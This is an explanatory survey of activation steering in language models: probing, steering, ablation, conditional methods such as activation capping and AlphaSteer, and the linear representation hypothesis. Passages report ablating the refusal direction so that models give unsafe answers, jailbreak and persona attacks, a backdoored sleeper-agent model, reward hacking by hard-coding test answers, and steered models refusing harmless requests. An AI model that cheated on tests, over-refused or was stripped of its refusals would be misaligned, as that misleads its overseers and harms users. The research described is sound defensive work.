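# Fixed and Input-Conditional Interventions on Language Model Activations, and What Each Assumes about Representation

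## Hidden states, concept directions and the experiments done on them

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same. In the simplest version, a researcher adds the same list of numbers to the model's internal state on every input. Other versions edit the state only when it suggests a certain type of input, such as a harmful request, or compute a different edit for each input. Which version makes sense depends a good deal on how models represent concepts like harm, truth or refusal. The evidence about that comes from experiments on the same internal numbers.

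### From text to hidden states

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) breaks this process into five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might become 1777). Second, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. Third, a stack of layers transforms these vectors in sequence, mixing in information from the rest of the text. Fourth, the model converts the last layer's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Fifth, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

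Steering happens in the third step. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two components. Attention carries information from one token position to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each position separately. Neither one overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, if one leaves out some rescaling steps as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, the vector after layer ℓ is

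h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is the **hidden state**, or activation, written h. It is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Adding a vector by hand is a fairly natural way to intervene on a transformer, because the vector enters the stream in the same way as the output of the model's own components, and later layers work on the total.

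The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). A twenty-token prompt therefore produces 640 hidden states, one per token at each layer, before the model begins its reply.

Researchers can usually learn very little from a single one of those 4,096 numbers. Barez and colleagues explain that the architecture of the residual stream gives no special role to individual coordinates. A concept can therefore lie along any direction in the space, involving many coordinates at once, so researchers look for directions.

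### Measuring a hidden state against a direction

The geometry is the same in two dimensions as in 4,096. For example, the concept direction v = (4, 3) and the hidden state h = (0, 5) have a dot product of 0×4 + 5×3 = 15, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Both vectors have length 5, by the Pythagorean theorem.

Dividing the dot product by the length of v gives 15/5 = 3. This is the **projection** of h onto v, the distance h extends in v's direction. "Projection" can also mean the part of h that lies along v, here the vector (2.4, 1.8), whose length is 3. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the **cosine similarity**, 15/(5×5) = 0.6. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling h to (0, 10) doubles its projection to 6 but leaves its cosine similarity with v at 0.6, because cosine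 similarity depends only on direction. Projection is the usual measure of how strongly a concept is present.

The direction itself has to come from somewhere. The commonest recipe is the **difference of means**. A researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that lack it, records the hidden states at some layer, and computes

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it).

Suppose the two inputs with the concept give (4, 6) and (6, 4), and the two without it give (0, 3) and (2, 1). The means are (5, 5) and (1, 2), and their difference is the v = (4, 3) used above. Averaging cancels random variation among the examples, such as in topic or phrasing, but keeps every systematic difference between the two groups, including differences the researcher did not intend. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built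 their vectors from multiple-choice questions by comparing the hidden states at answers that show a behaviour with those at answers that do not. They had to randomise which answer was "A" and which was "B", because otherwise the vector might have captured the difference between the two letters.

The best-known example is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They took the difference of means between the two sets at every layer, at each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. From these many candidates, they kept the one for each model that, on a separate set of instructions, was best at switching refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change. The refusal direction was therefore selected for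 its effect on behaviour, and a difference of means from an arbitrary layer may work much less well.

### Probing, steering and ablation

Researchers do three main kinds of experiment with hidden states and directions.

**Probing** tests whether a concept can be predicted from the hidden state h. The researcher trains a simple classifier, the probe, to detect the concept and then checks it on new examples. A linear probe takes the dot product of h with a learned direction, which is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and compares the result with a cut-off. A difference of means can replace the learned direction. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They used the difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was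 doing something dangerous. Projections onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

High accuracy can also mislead, because a flexible enough probe may learn patterns of its own. One check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

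**Steering** asks whether adding the direction changes behaviour. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and compares the model's output with and without the change. With α = 1, the example hidden state moves from (0, 5) to (4, 8), and its projection onto v rises from 3 to 8. A negative α pushes the other way. Where to add the vector is a further choice: Arditi and colleagues added theirs at one layer and at every token position, Tan and colleagues at one layer and only at the last position. Too large an α can make the text incoherent.

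**Ablation** tests whether removing the direction changes behaviour. The researcher subtracts from h the part that lies along v. In the example, this leaves (0, 5) − (2.4, 1.8) = (−2.4, 3.2), whose dot product with v is zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every position so that no later layer could add the direction back. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the instructions, but with the direction ablated, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers.

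### Why one yes does not imply another

Refusal gives a positive result in both interventions: adding the direction brings refusals on, and removing it suppresses them. Many concepts are less obliging.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a concept that they could read from a model's activations but could hardly use to steer it. They studied whether the model distinguishes gains and losses on paper from ones already settled, a distinction that affects how much risk people take next. They computed a difference of means from 756 matched pairs of prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The resulting direction separated settled from unsettled outcomes on held-out prompts. They then added the direction, at several strengths and with both signs, while the model chose wagers. The median change was zero every time. On a scale of 1 to 1,000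 Swiss francs, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "settled" and by 12 when they pushed towards "on paper".

One explanation is that the hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into components and compared those a probe relies on with those that affect the model's true-or-false answers. Changing many of the components the probe relies on changed the probe's output but not the model's answer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a partial remedy, which is to restrict probes to directions that have a large effect on later computation. This made the probes much better steering vectors and lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes seem to put some of their weight on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later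 computation.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering multimodal models works best somewhat before the layer where a concept is easiest to read, perhaps because there is less room to change the concept by that layer. Walsh and Barkett's null result should therefore be treated with caution, since their main steering runs all used layer 18. In a rougher follow-up, they asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled, and strong steering raised the share of "settled" verdicts only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Steering along this direction at layer 18 may simply be a poor way to change the concept, in which case the null result is weaker evidence about whether the concept influences wagers.

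Steering can also succeed when one method of reading the hidden states fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks on six models, using vectors that prompt a model to carry out a task. For naming a country's capital, adding the vector at layer 4 of a Llama model gave 88.0% accuracy. Applying the model's own output step to its intermediate hidden states, however, recovered the right answer at most 5.6% of the time. This method is cruder than a trained probe, which might have found more, so the gap shows only that one way of reading the hidden states failed.

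Steering and ablation can also give different results. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not fully erase language identity. The most likely reason is that models store this information in more than one place. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues warn that a model may still use a concept even if ablation leaves its behaviour unchanged. A large change in behaviour is also ambiguous, because removing a direction can damage other concepts that partly share it.

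### The linear representation hypothesis

All three experiments are based on the **linear representation hypothesis**, which is, informally, the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, and that a state further along a direction has more of the concept. The idea goes back to earlier systems that gave each word a single vector. Braun recounts that in those systems, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "queen", as though there were one direction for gender and another for royalty.

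The strong form of the hypothesis covers all or nearly all concepts, while the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The strong form looks hard to defend. Braun cites experiments on small networks in which moving outward along an axis led from one class to a different one, where the hypothesis would predict a stronger form of the first class. Successful steering with a direction does not settle whether the hypothesis holds. A direction that controls refusal may be only one of several structures in the model that affect refusal, and steering with it would still work.

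### The cost of adding a vector everywhere

Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, whatever the direction represents. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Lee and colleagues similarly made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro.

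Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how often models refuse harmless prompts when a refusal vector is added to every input. They started from harmful prompts that each model had answered, and added reworded, translated and misspelt versions. For every such prompt, they also wrote ten harmless ones that borrowed its structure or its alarming vocabulary. On Gemma 3 4B, adding the vector raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 98.8% to 28.4%. On the three other models in the main comparison, that share was between 47.8% and 66.8% with the vector added.

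Those harmless prompts were chosen to be easily confused with harmful ones, so the intervention would probably affect everyday requests less, but it would still affect them. The instructions that Arditi and colleagues used were ordinary ones picked at random, and the same intervention in *PatchBench* cut Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 58.4% to 41.2%.

The vector can be applied only when the input looks harmful, instead of to every input. This requires classifying inputs from their hidden states, and a classification error can lead the model to refuse a harmless question or answer a harmful one.

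## What makes an intervention fixed or conditional

To steer some inputs and leave others alone, a researcher has to make the edit depend on the hidden state. One formula covers most ways of doing this:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v(h).

Here α is the strength, as before, g(h) is a number computed from the hidden state, and v(h) is a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. Everything after the plus sign is the **displacement**, the difference between the hidden state after the intervention and before it. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with a constant v and with g between 0 and 1. If g can also go above 1 or below 0, the formula covers other interventions, including ablation.

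If g is always 1 and v never changes, the formula describes ordinary steering with a constant vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) objects that such methods treat every input as if it needed changing. If g is 0 on some hidden states and 1 on others, the result is a gated constant vector, as in the conditional activation steering of Lee and colleagues. If g can also take values in between, the vector is continuously scaled, for example by the output of a probe. v itself can also vary with h, as in *IDEEA* (2026), which picks a direction for each input from a set of candidates.

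A method's description does not always show whether it is fixed or conditional. Fereidouni and colleagues start from a single steering vector, but at each token they drop some of its entries depending on the current values of those coordinates, so the displacement can point in a different direction on each input.

The gate can also use a different hidden state from the one the vector changes, such as one from an earlier layer or from the end of the prompt. In a taxonomy of steering methods in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) note that conditional activation steering checks the prompt and then leaves the vector on or off for the whole reply. Once the vector is on, it behaves exactly like a constant vector. Other gates run at every token, so they can turn the vector on for one sentence of a reply and off for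 the next.

### One rule, many displacements

Ablation shows why the word "fixed" needs some care. For a direction u of length 1, the rule is

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

Ablating a direction u applies the same rule to every input. Because the rule is linear, it can be built into the model's weights in advance. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) does this by replacing each matrix W whose output enters the residual stream with W − uuᵀW. The edited model then runs the same computation on every input, with no separate step to check whether to intervene. But the displacement is −(h·u)u, which depends on how far the hidden state h already extends along u. In the general formula, ablation therefore has a constant direction and a varying g.

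So an intervention can follow a fixed rule while its displacement varies with the hidden state. Adding a constant vector fixes both the rule and the displacement. To leave harmless requests unaffected, an intervention needs a displacement that is zero, or close to zero, on the hidden states those requests produce. A varying displacement does not guarantee this. Ablation, for example, leaves a hidden state unchanged only if that state has no component along u.

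For example, suppose u = (1, 0) and four hidden states differ only in their first coordinate, which is their component along u. The table shows how much each of four rules changes that coordinate. The second coordinate stays at 1 throughout.

| Hidden state | Add 2u | Ablate u | Raise the u-component to at least 1 | Add 2u only if h·u is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
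| (0.5, 1) | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| (−3, 1) | +2 | +3 | +4 | +2 |

Adding 2u shifts all four states equally, so the differences between them stay the same. Ablation maps all four to (0, 1), so any distinction encoded in the u-component is lost at that point in the network.

The last two rules give identical results on (3, 1) and (−1, 1), so an experiment that used only inputs like these could not distinguish them. They differ on (0.5, 1), where the first coordinate is below 1 but not negative, so only the minimum rule changes it. They also differ on (−3, 1), where the minimum rule adds 4 to bring the first coordinate to 1, while the gate adds its usual 2 and leaves it at −1.

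The two rules also behave differently near their thresholds. Under the gated rule, a state at −0.1 moves to 1.9 while a state at 0.1 stays put, so a tiny difference between two inputs can become a large one, and the states change order. Under the minimum rule, the displacement shrinks to zero as a state approaches 1, so it matters much less which side of the threshold a state falls on. The minimum rule can still move a state further than the constant vector does, and it moves (−3, 1) twice as far.

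*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) proposes a similar intervention that raises or lowers the component along a direction to a chosen level, measured relative to the average of examples without the behaviour. Ablation always sets the component to zero, which may correspond to an unpredictable amount of the behaviour. Setting the component to 1 in the example would give displacements of −2, +0.5, +2 and +4. These match the minimum rule except at (3, 1), which the minimum rule leaves unchanged and this intervention moves by −2.

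### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to a model's persona. Developers train chat models to reply as a helpful Assistant character, but the models can slip into other characters. To find a direction that separates the Assistant from these, Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded the average hidden state over each set of replies. They then computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the mean for full role-play from the mean for ordinary Assistant replies. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI made them drift away.

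Their intervention, activation capping, holds the component along the axis at or above a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two cases. If h·v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is smaller, the minimum is negative, so the rule adds a positive multiple of v, which raises the projection to exactly τ. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 1, this is the third rule in the table. The name is slightly confusing because the threshold is a lower limit. Meek and colleagues call this rule a floor and use "cap" only for a rule that holds a component below an upper limit.

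Capping is a borderline case for the definitions because the projection onto v determines whether the intervention acts, and v is also the direction in which it acts. The displacement is zero over a region of hidden states, as with a gate, but outside that region its size varies continuously.

Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a collection of 912,000 samples that mixed Assistant replies with role-play. This threshold is close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies. If those replies are spread fairly evenly around their average, about half of them fall below τ and receive some push. Capping therefore affects ordinary conversations as well as strange ones, but it probably does little damage to the ordinary ones because most of those pushes are small.

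In their main test, Lu and colleagues paired harmful questions with system prompts, the text that sets up a model's role. Each prompt asked the model to play a character likely to answer the question. Without any intervention, these 1,100 attacks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping at one layer had little useful effect, so they applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the threshold by searching for the best trade-off on these same tests, so the result probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

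They also replayed individual conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the unmodified model's reply endorsed the idea. With capping, the reply treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

Lu and colleagues also reduced harmful replies by adding a constant vector towards the Assistant, so none of this shows that the condition is what helped. Meek and colleagues compared conditional and fixed interventions more directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. They built a "hacking" direction from passages in which the model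 decided to cheat or declined to. At every reasoning token, they then either set an upper limit on the activation's component along that direction or subtracted a constant vector.

Without steering, the model cheated in 27% of runs and solved 75% of the same problems with their original tests. Capping at its two strictest thresholds and the constant vector at its two highest strengths all reduced cheating to 0%. Solve rates were 72% and 73% with capping, and 77% and 70% with the constant vector. Each rate comes from only 60 runs, so the differences in solve rate are well within the noise.

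Meek and colleagues base their case for capping on how far it moves the model's activations. They measured this displacement against the activations' natural spread, counting untouched tokens as zero, and argue that smaller and rarer edits are less likely to cause side effects. That seems plausible, particularly for side effects that a coding benchmark would miss, but their results don't yet show a benefit in behaviour.

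Capping also assumes that the projection means the same thing wherever it acts, and two later findings make this doubtful for the Assistant Axis. In a small experiment, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applied capping to Qwen 3 32B only while the model was writing its own replies. The projection during the user's messages was largely independent of the model's adopted persona. If so, capping at every token also edits hidden states on which the axis measures something else, perhaps a feature of the user. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reports that adding a vector along the axis in the same model moved the projection back towards the Assistant range without restoring the measured behaviour. That test used a constant vector at one layer, which is weaker than Lu and colleagues' setup, but it still shows that a projection in the Assistant range doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.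 Lu and colleagues also think a single direction probably fails to capture the whole persona.

### AlphaSteer: selective without a threshold

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted to make models refuse malicious prompts while leaving benign ones alone, and they did it without any threshold. Their rule is

h′ = h + αDh,

where D is a square matrix, computed separately for each layer they steer. The matrix should turn malicious activations into a refusal vector r and benign activations into roughly zero. They took r from malicious prompts only, as the difference of means between those the model refused and those it answered.

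Constructing D starts with the benign activations. Suppose these are (2, 0) and (5, 0) in two dimensions, a malicious prompt gives (3, 4), and r = (−1, 1).

The first step is to find the **null space**, the set of directions along which benign activations have no component. In the example it is the vertical axis, because both benign states have a second coordinate of 0. With thousands of dimensions and prompts, Sheng and colleagues place the benign activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H and compute HHᵀ, which has one row per entry of the hidden state, however many prompts are used. For any direction x of length 1, xᵀHHᵀx is the sum of the squared projections of all the benign activations onto x, so it is zero only if every projection is zero. The null space therefore consists of the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero, which are the directions that HHᵀ maps to zero. In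 the example, HHᵀ has eigenvalue 29 (4 + 25) for the horizontal axis and 0 for the vertical one.

The second step is to build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a hidden state lying in the null space. Here P turns (5, 0) into (0, 0) and (3, 4) into (0, 4).

The third step is to write D as a product, D = MP, and fit M. D maps the benign activations in H to zero whatever M is, because P removes them first. Sheng and colleagues can therefore choose M so that MP maps the malicious activations as close to r as possible, using least squares with a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting. Without the penalty, the example gives Dh = (h₂/4)r, where h₂ is the second coordinate of h. The state (3, 4) receives all of r, (5, 0) receives nothing, and a new state at (4, 2) would receive half of r.

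Sheng and colleagues describe the method as constructing a steering vector for each prompt, which suggests an input-dependent direction. Their own solution implies something simpler. Since they fit D to send every malicious activation to the same r, the formula for the best fit always reduces to

Dh = (w·h)r

for some vector w, just as in the example. At a given layer, the displacement always lies along r, and only its size changes. AlphaSteer is thus a continuously scaled constant vector, and the scale w·h is the weighted sum that a linear probe would compute before applying its cut-off.

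Algebraically, this is also very close to ablation, which is another fixed linear function of h. Ablation changes most inputs because most hidden states have some component along u, whereas AlphaSteer hardly affects benign inputs because their hidden states have almost no component along w. Its selectivity comes from where benign activations lie, so it holds only if new benign prompts produce activations in the same region.

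In practice the region is only approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, and that many activations will generally have some component in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space. They therefore treated the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining 40% of directions accounted for 96% to 99% of the squared length of new benign activations. The other 1% to 4% can contribute to the displacement. Treating 99% of the eigenvalues as zero raised refusal of attacks, but performance on ordinary tasks collapsed.

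For the main evaluation, Sheng and colleagues disguised 100 harmful questions with seven jailbreak methods, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. None of these methods appeared in the data they had used to fit D. The utility score averages results on borderline but safe questions, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems. "Constant r" means adding the same refusal vector to every input.

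| Model | Attacks refused: no steering | Constant r | AlphaSteer | Utility: no steering | Constant r | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

This comparison supports conditioning much more clearly than the reward-hacking one, because both interventions use the same vector r. Making its size depend on the input preserved nearly all of the utility that the constant version destroyed, though it missed a few attacks. The weakest result was on Llama, which refused only 63% of requests hidden in a cipher when steered with AlphaSteer.

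Behaviour can change abruptly even when the intervention has no threshold. Against one variant of FlipAttack, which disguises requests by flipping characters or words, the steered Llama model refused none of the requests at a strength (α) of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. The displacement grows in proportion to α, at least at the first layer steered, but the model's replies may not change until the displacement is large enough.

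*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* criticises AlphaSteer for needing a number of parameters that grows with the square of the hidden state's size, which invites overfitting when data are scarce. That count is correct for D as a matrix, but it overstates the method's flexibility because the fitted D is determined by the two vectors w and r. Scarce data are a problem for a different reason, which is that a small benign sample gives a poor picture of where benign activations lie. When Sheng and colleagues cut the benign set to 3,000 prompts, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and its rate of answering the borderline but safe questions fell from 91.2% to 58%. However, the benign set doesn't have to include every subject. Llama's scores on the mathematics problems did not fall when all the mathematics was removed from the set.

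### The type of input and the position of the activation

Capping and AlphaSteer condition on different properties of the activation. Capping depends on how far the activation already extends in the direction of the edit. AlphaSteer depends on w·h, which indicates the type of input, and pushes the activation along r, a different direction from w.

Suppose a researcher applied the minimum rule to the refusal direction and raised every hidden state to the level typical of refused requests. Harmless requests normally have a low refusal component, so they would get the largest push, and the model would refuse them. A rule that depends only on position cannot make the model respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, because it moves both towards the same target. Such a rule suits the Assistant Axis because the aim there is roughly the same persona whatever the user asks. Even there,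 the rule does not take into account whether a departure from that persona is good or bad. Lu and colleagues found that an "angel" and a "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers, so the capping rule would pull both back by a similar amount.

Conditioning on type has the opposite weakness, because a gate that detects a harmful request adds the full vector even if the model is already about to refuse. The excess can accumulate when the intervention runs at many layers. After raising a component at one layer, a minimum rule adds only whatever is still missing at the next, whereas a gated intervention adds the full vector again at every layer where the gate is on.

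Some methods use both kinds of information. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses one factor to weaken the edit when an activation already points in the desired direction, and another to turn steering off for prompts unlike any in the data used to build the steering vector. The factors have to be separate because an unfamiliar prompt's activation can happen to point in the undesired direction, and the first factor alone would then edit it strongly.

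Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether a method that already responds to input type improves when it also uses the activation's position. They started with a gate that scales the vector according to how toxic the context appears. They then added a check that edits a coordinate only if its current value is more typical of toxic text than of non-toxic text, and a filter that drops coordinates carrying little information about toxicity. Gemma 3 4B produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering. Under the same limit on lost capability, the rate was 3.52% with the original gate and 0.48% with both additions. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the check on current values.

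## What a constant vector presupposes about concepts

Making an intervention depend on the input takes extra work, such as fitting a gate, choosing a threshold or computing a matrix. A constant vector avoids all of this, and it would be the better choice if five premises held:

1. The concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.
2. The direction is the same in every context.
3. Later layers respond to that direction in the same way in every context.
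4. One strength suits all inputs.
5. The vector does little harm on inputs that don't need it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates two claims that the literature often conflates. The first, about representation, is that a linear probe can read the concept from the model's hidden states. The second, about use, is that the model's later computation uses that representation to produce its output. Premises 1 and 2 are about representation, and the other three are mainly about use. The right strength also depends on representation, because inputs start at different distances from the target. Harm depends partly on what the user wants, since a vector that makes a model write in French is harmless to someone who always wants French.

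Steering needs only the premises about use. If adding v has the right effect on every input, it doesn't matter whether the model represents the concept as v. The premises about representation give a reason to expect that a vector computed from a few hundred examples will work on very different inputs.

### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that researchers mean when they call a concept linear:

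- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs are parallel, so the vector from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the one from "man" to "woman".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

A constant steering vector relies on the intervention sense, but the evidence behind it is often a difference of means or a probe.

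Park and colleagues relate the three senses at the very end of the model, where the mathematics is simplest. There the model compares its final hidden state h with an output vector γ(y) for each word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

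Suppose the difference in brackets points in the same direction, γ_W, for every male–female pair. Then the log-odds for each pair are a positive multiple of h·γ_W, the score of a linear probe. The subspace sense, applied to output vectors, therefore implies the measurement sense.

Now add a vector v to h. The log-odds of "queen" change in proportion to v·γ_W, and those of some other concept Z, such as French against English, in proportion to v·γ_Z. A clean steering vector for gender must therefore satisfy

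v·γ_W > 0 and v·γ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues prove that such a vector results from comparing contexts that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", provided that all such comparisons give the same direction. The subspace sense, applied to hidden states, thus implies the intervention sense.

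The probe direction and the steering vector can still differ. Suppose the gender probe is (1, 1) and the language probe is (0, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the hidden state raises the gender score by 2 but also raises the language score by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the gender score by 1 without changing the language score, so the steering vector that changes only the gender score is at 45° to the gender probe.

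A concept's probe direction and its steering vector would coincide if the probes for independently varying concepts were perpendicular. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", a generalised dot product under which these concepts are perpendicular by definition. This inner product converts each probe direction into the matching steering vector if there are enough such concepts to span the space. They estimate it from the covariance of the output vectors γ, which gives the steering vector v = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W for the probe direction γ_W.

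In tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, 26 of 27 concepts had a common direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After the words "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" was no longer among the five most likely. In a related test, the same vector hardly affected the choice between "king" and "King".

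In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are stored as lists of the same length. Suppose we change coordinates by doubling the first entry of every hidden state. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The two were parallel and now have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Comparing them, or using one as the other, therefore depends on a choice of geometry that papers often leave unstated. A probe can be a poor steering vector even when the model uses everything the probe reads.

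Park and colleagues' proofs cover concepts with two opposite values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. The guarantees apply only to the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues point out. This is a more serious limit for steering, because in experiments linear structure is usually clearest and steering most effective in middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

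The last layer is a special case because only a fixed linear step remains before the log-odds. Adding v there changes the log-odds between two given words by the same amount in every context, so premise 3 holds automatically. A vector added at layer 15 of 32 still passes through 17 nonlinear layers, and none of these proofs covers how those layers change it.

### Days of the week and the first premise

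The best-known evidence against premise 1 comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features (the pieces of information that make up a hidden state) that need several dimensions at once. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be independent parts, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would be parts that are never active together.

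Researchers found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. On a circle, one coordinate limits what the other can be, so the two are not independent.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They edited the hidden state at the day's token, moving it to another day's place on the circle and replacing everything else in it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can form such a representation without being able to do this arithmetic.

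If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, no constant vector can move every day to the next. The days are about 51° apart, so each step from one day to the next points about 51° away from the step before it. Seven steps return to the starting day, so they add up to zero, and a researcher who averaged them to get a steering vector would get the zero vector.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defends linearity. He concedes that his team's earlier definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He now uses "linear" only for the second, which requires that features add when they occur together and that a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can meet both requirements. Each point on it defines a ray from the centre with a fixed meaning, such as "Wednesday",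 so anyone interested in a single predefined property still has a direction to work with. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, so the dispute is partly about what "linear" means.

For steering, Olah's defence works when the target is a fixed value like "Wednesday", but not when it is a change like "one day later". Even with a fixed value, the strength needed depends on the starting day. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the model picks the day whose angle is closest, roughly as the interventions on Mistral suggest. Reaching Wednesday by pushing along its ray then requires a strength of just over 1 from Tuesday, 2.25 from Monday and 1.8 from Sunday. A strength of 2.3 would work from every day, but from Tuesday it would put the hidden state about three times as far from the centre as any real weekday.

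Olah also suggested that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this is a sign that the feature is really continuous. Engels and colleagues had found such shifts for phrases like "very late on Monday". Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion. Clock times shifted the hidden state towards neighbouring days by at most 6.3°, while the days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

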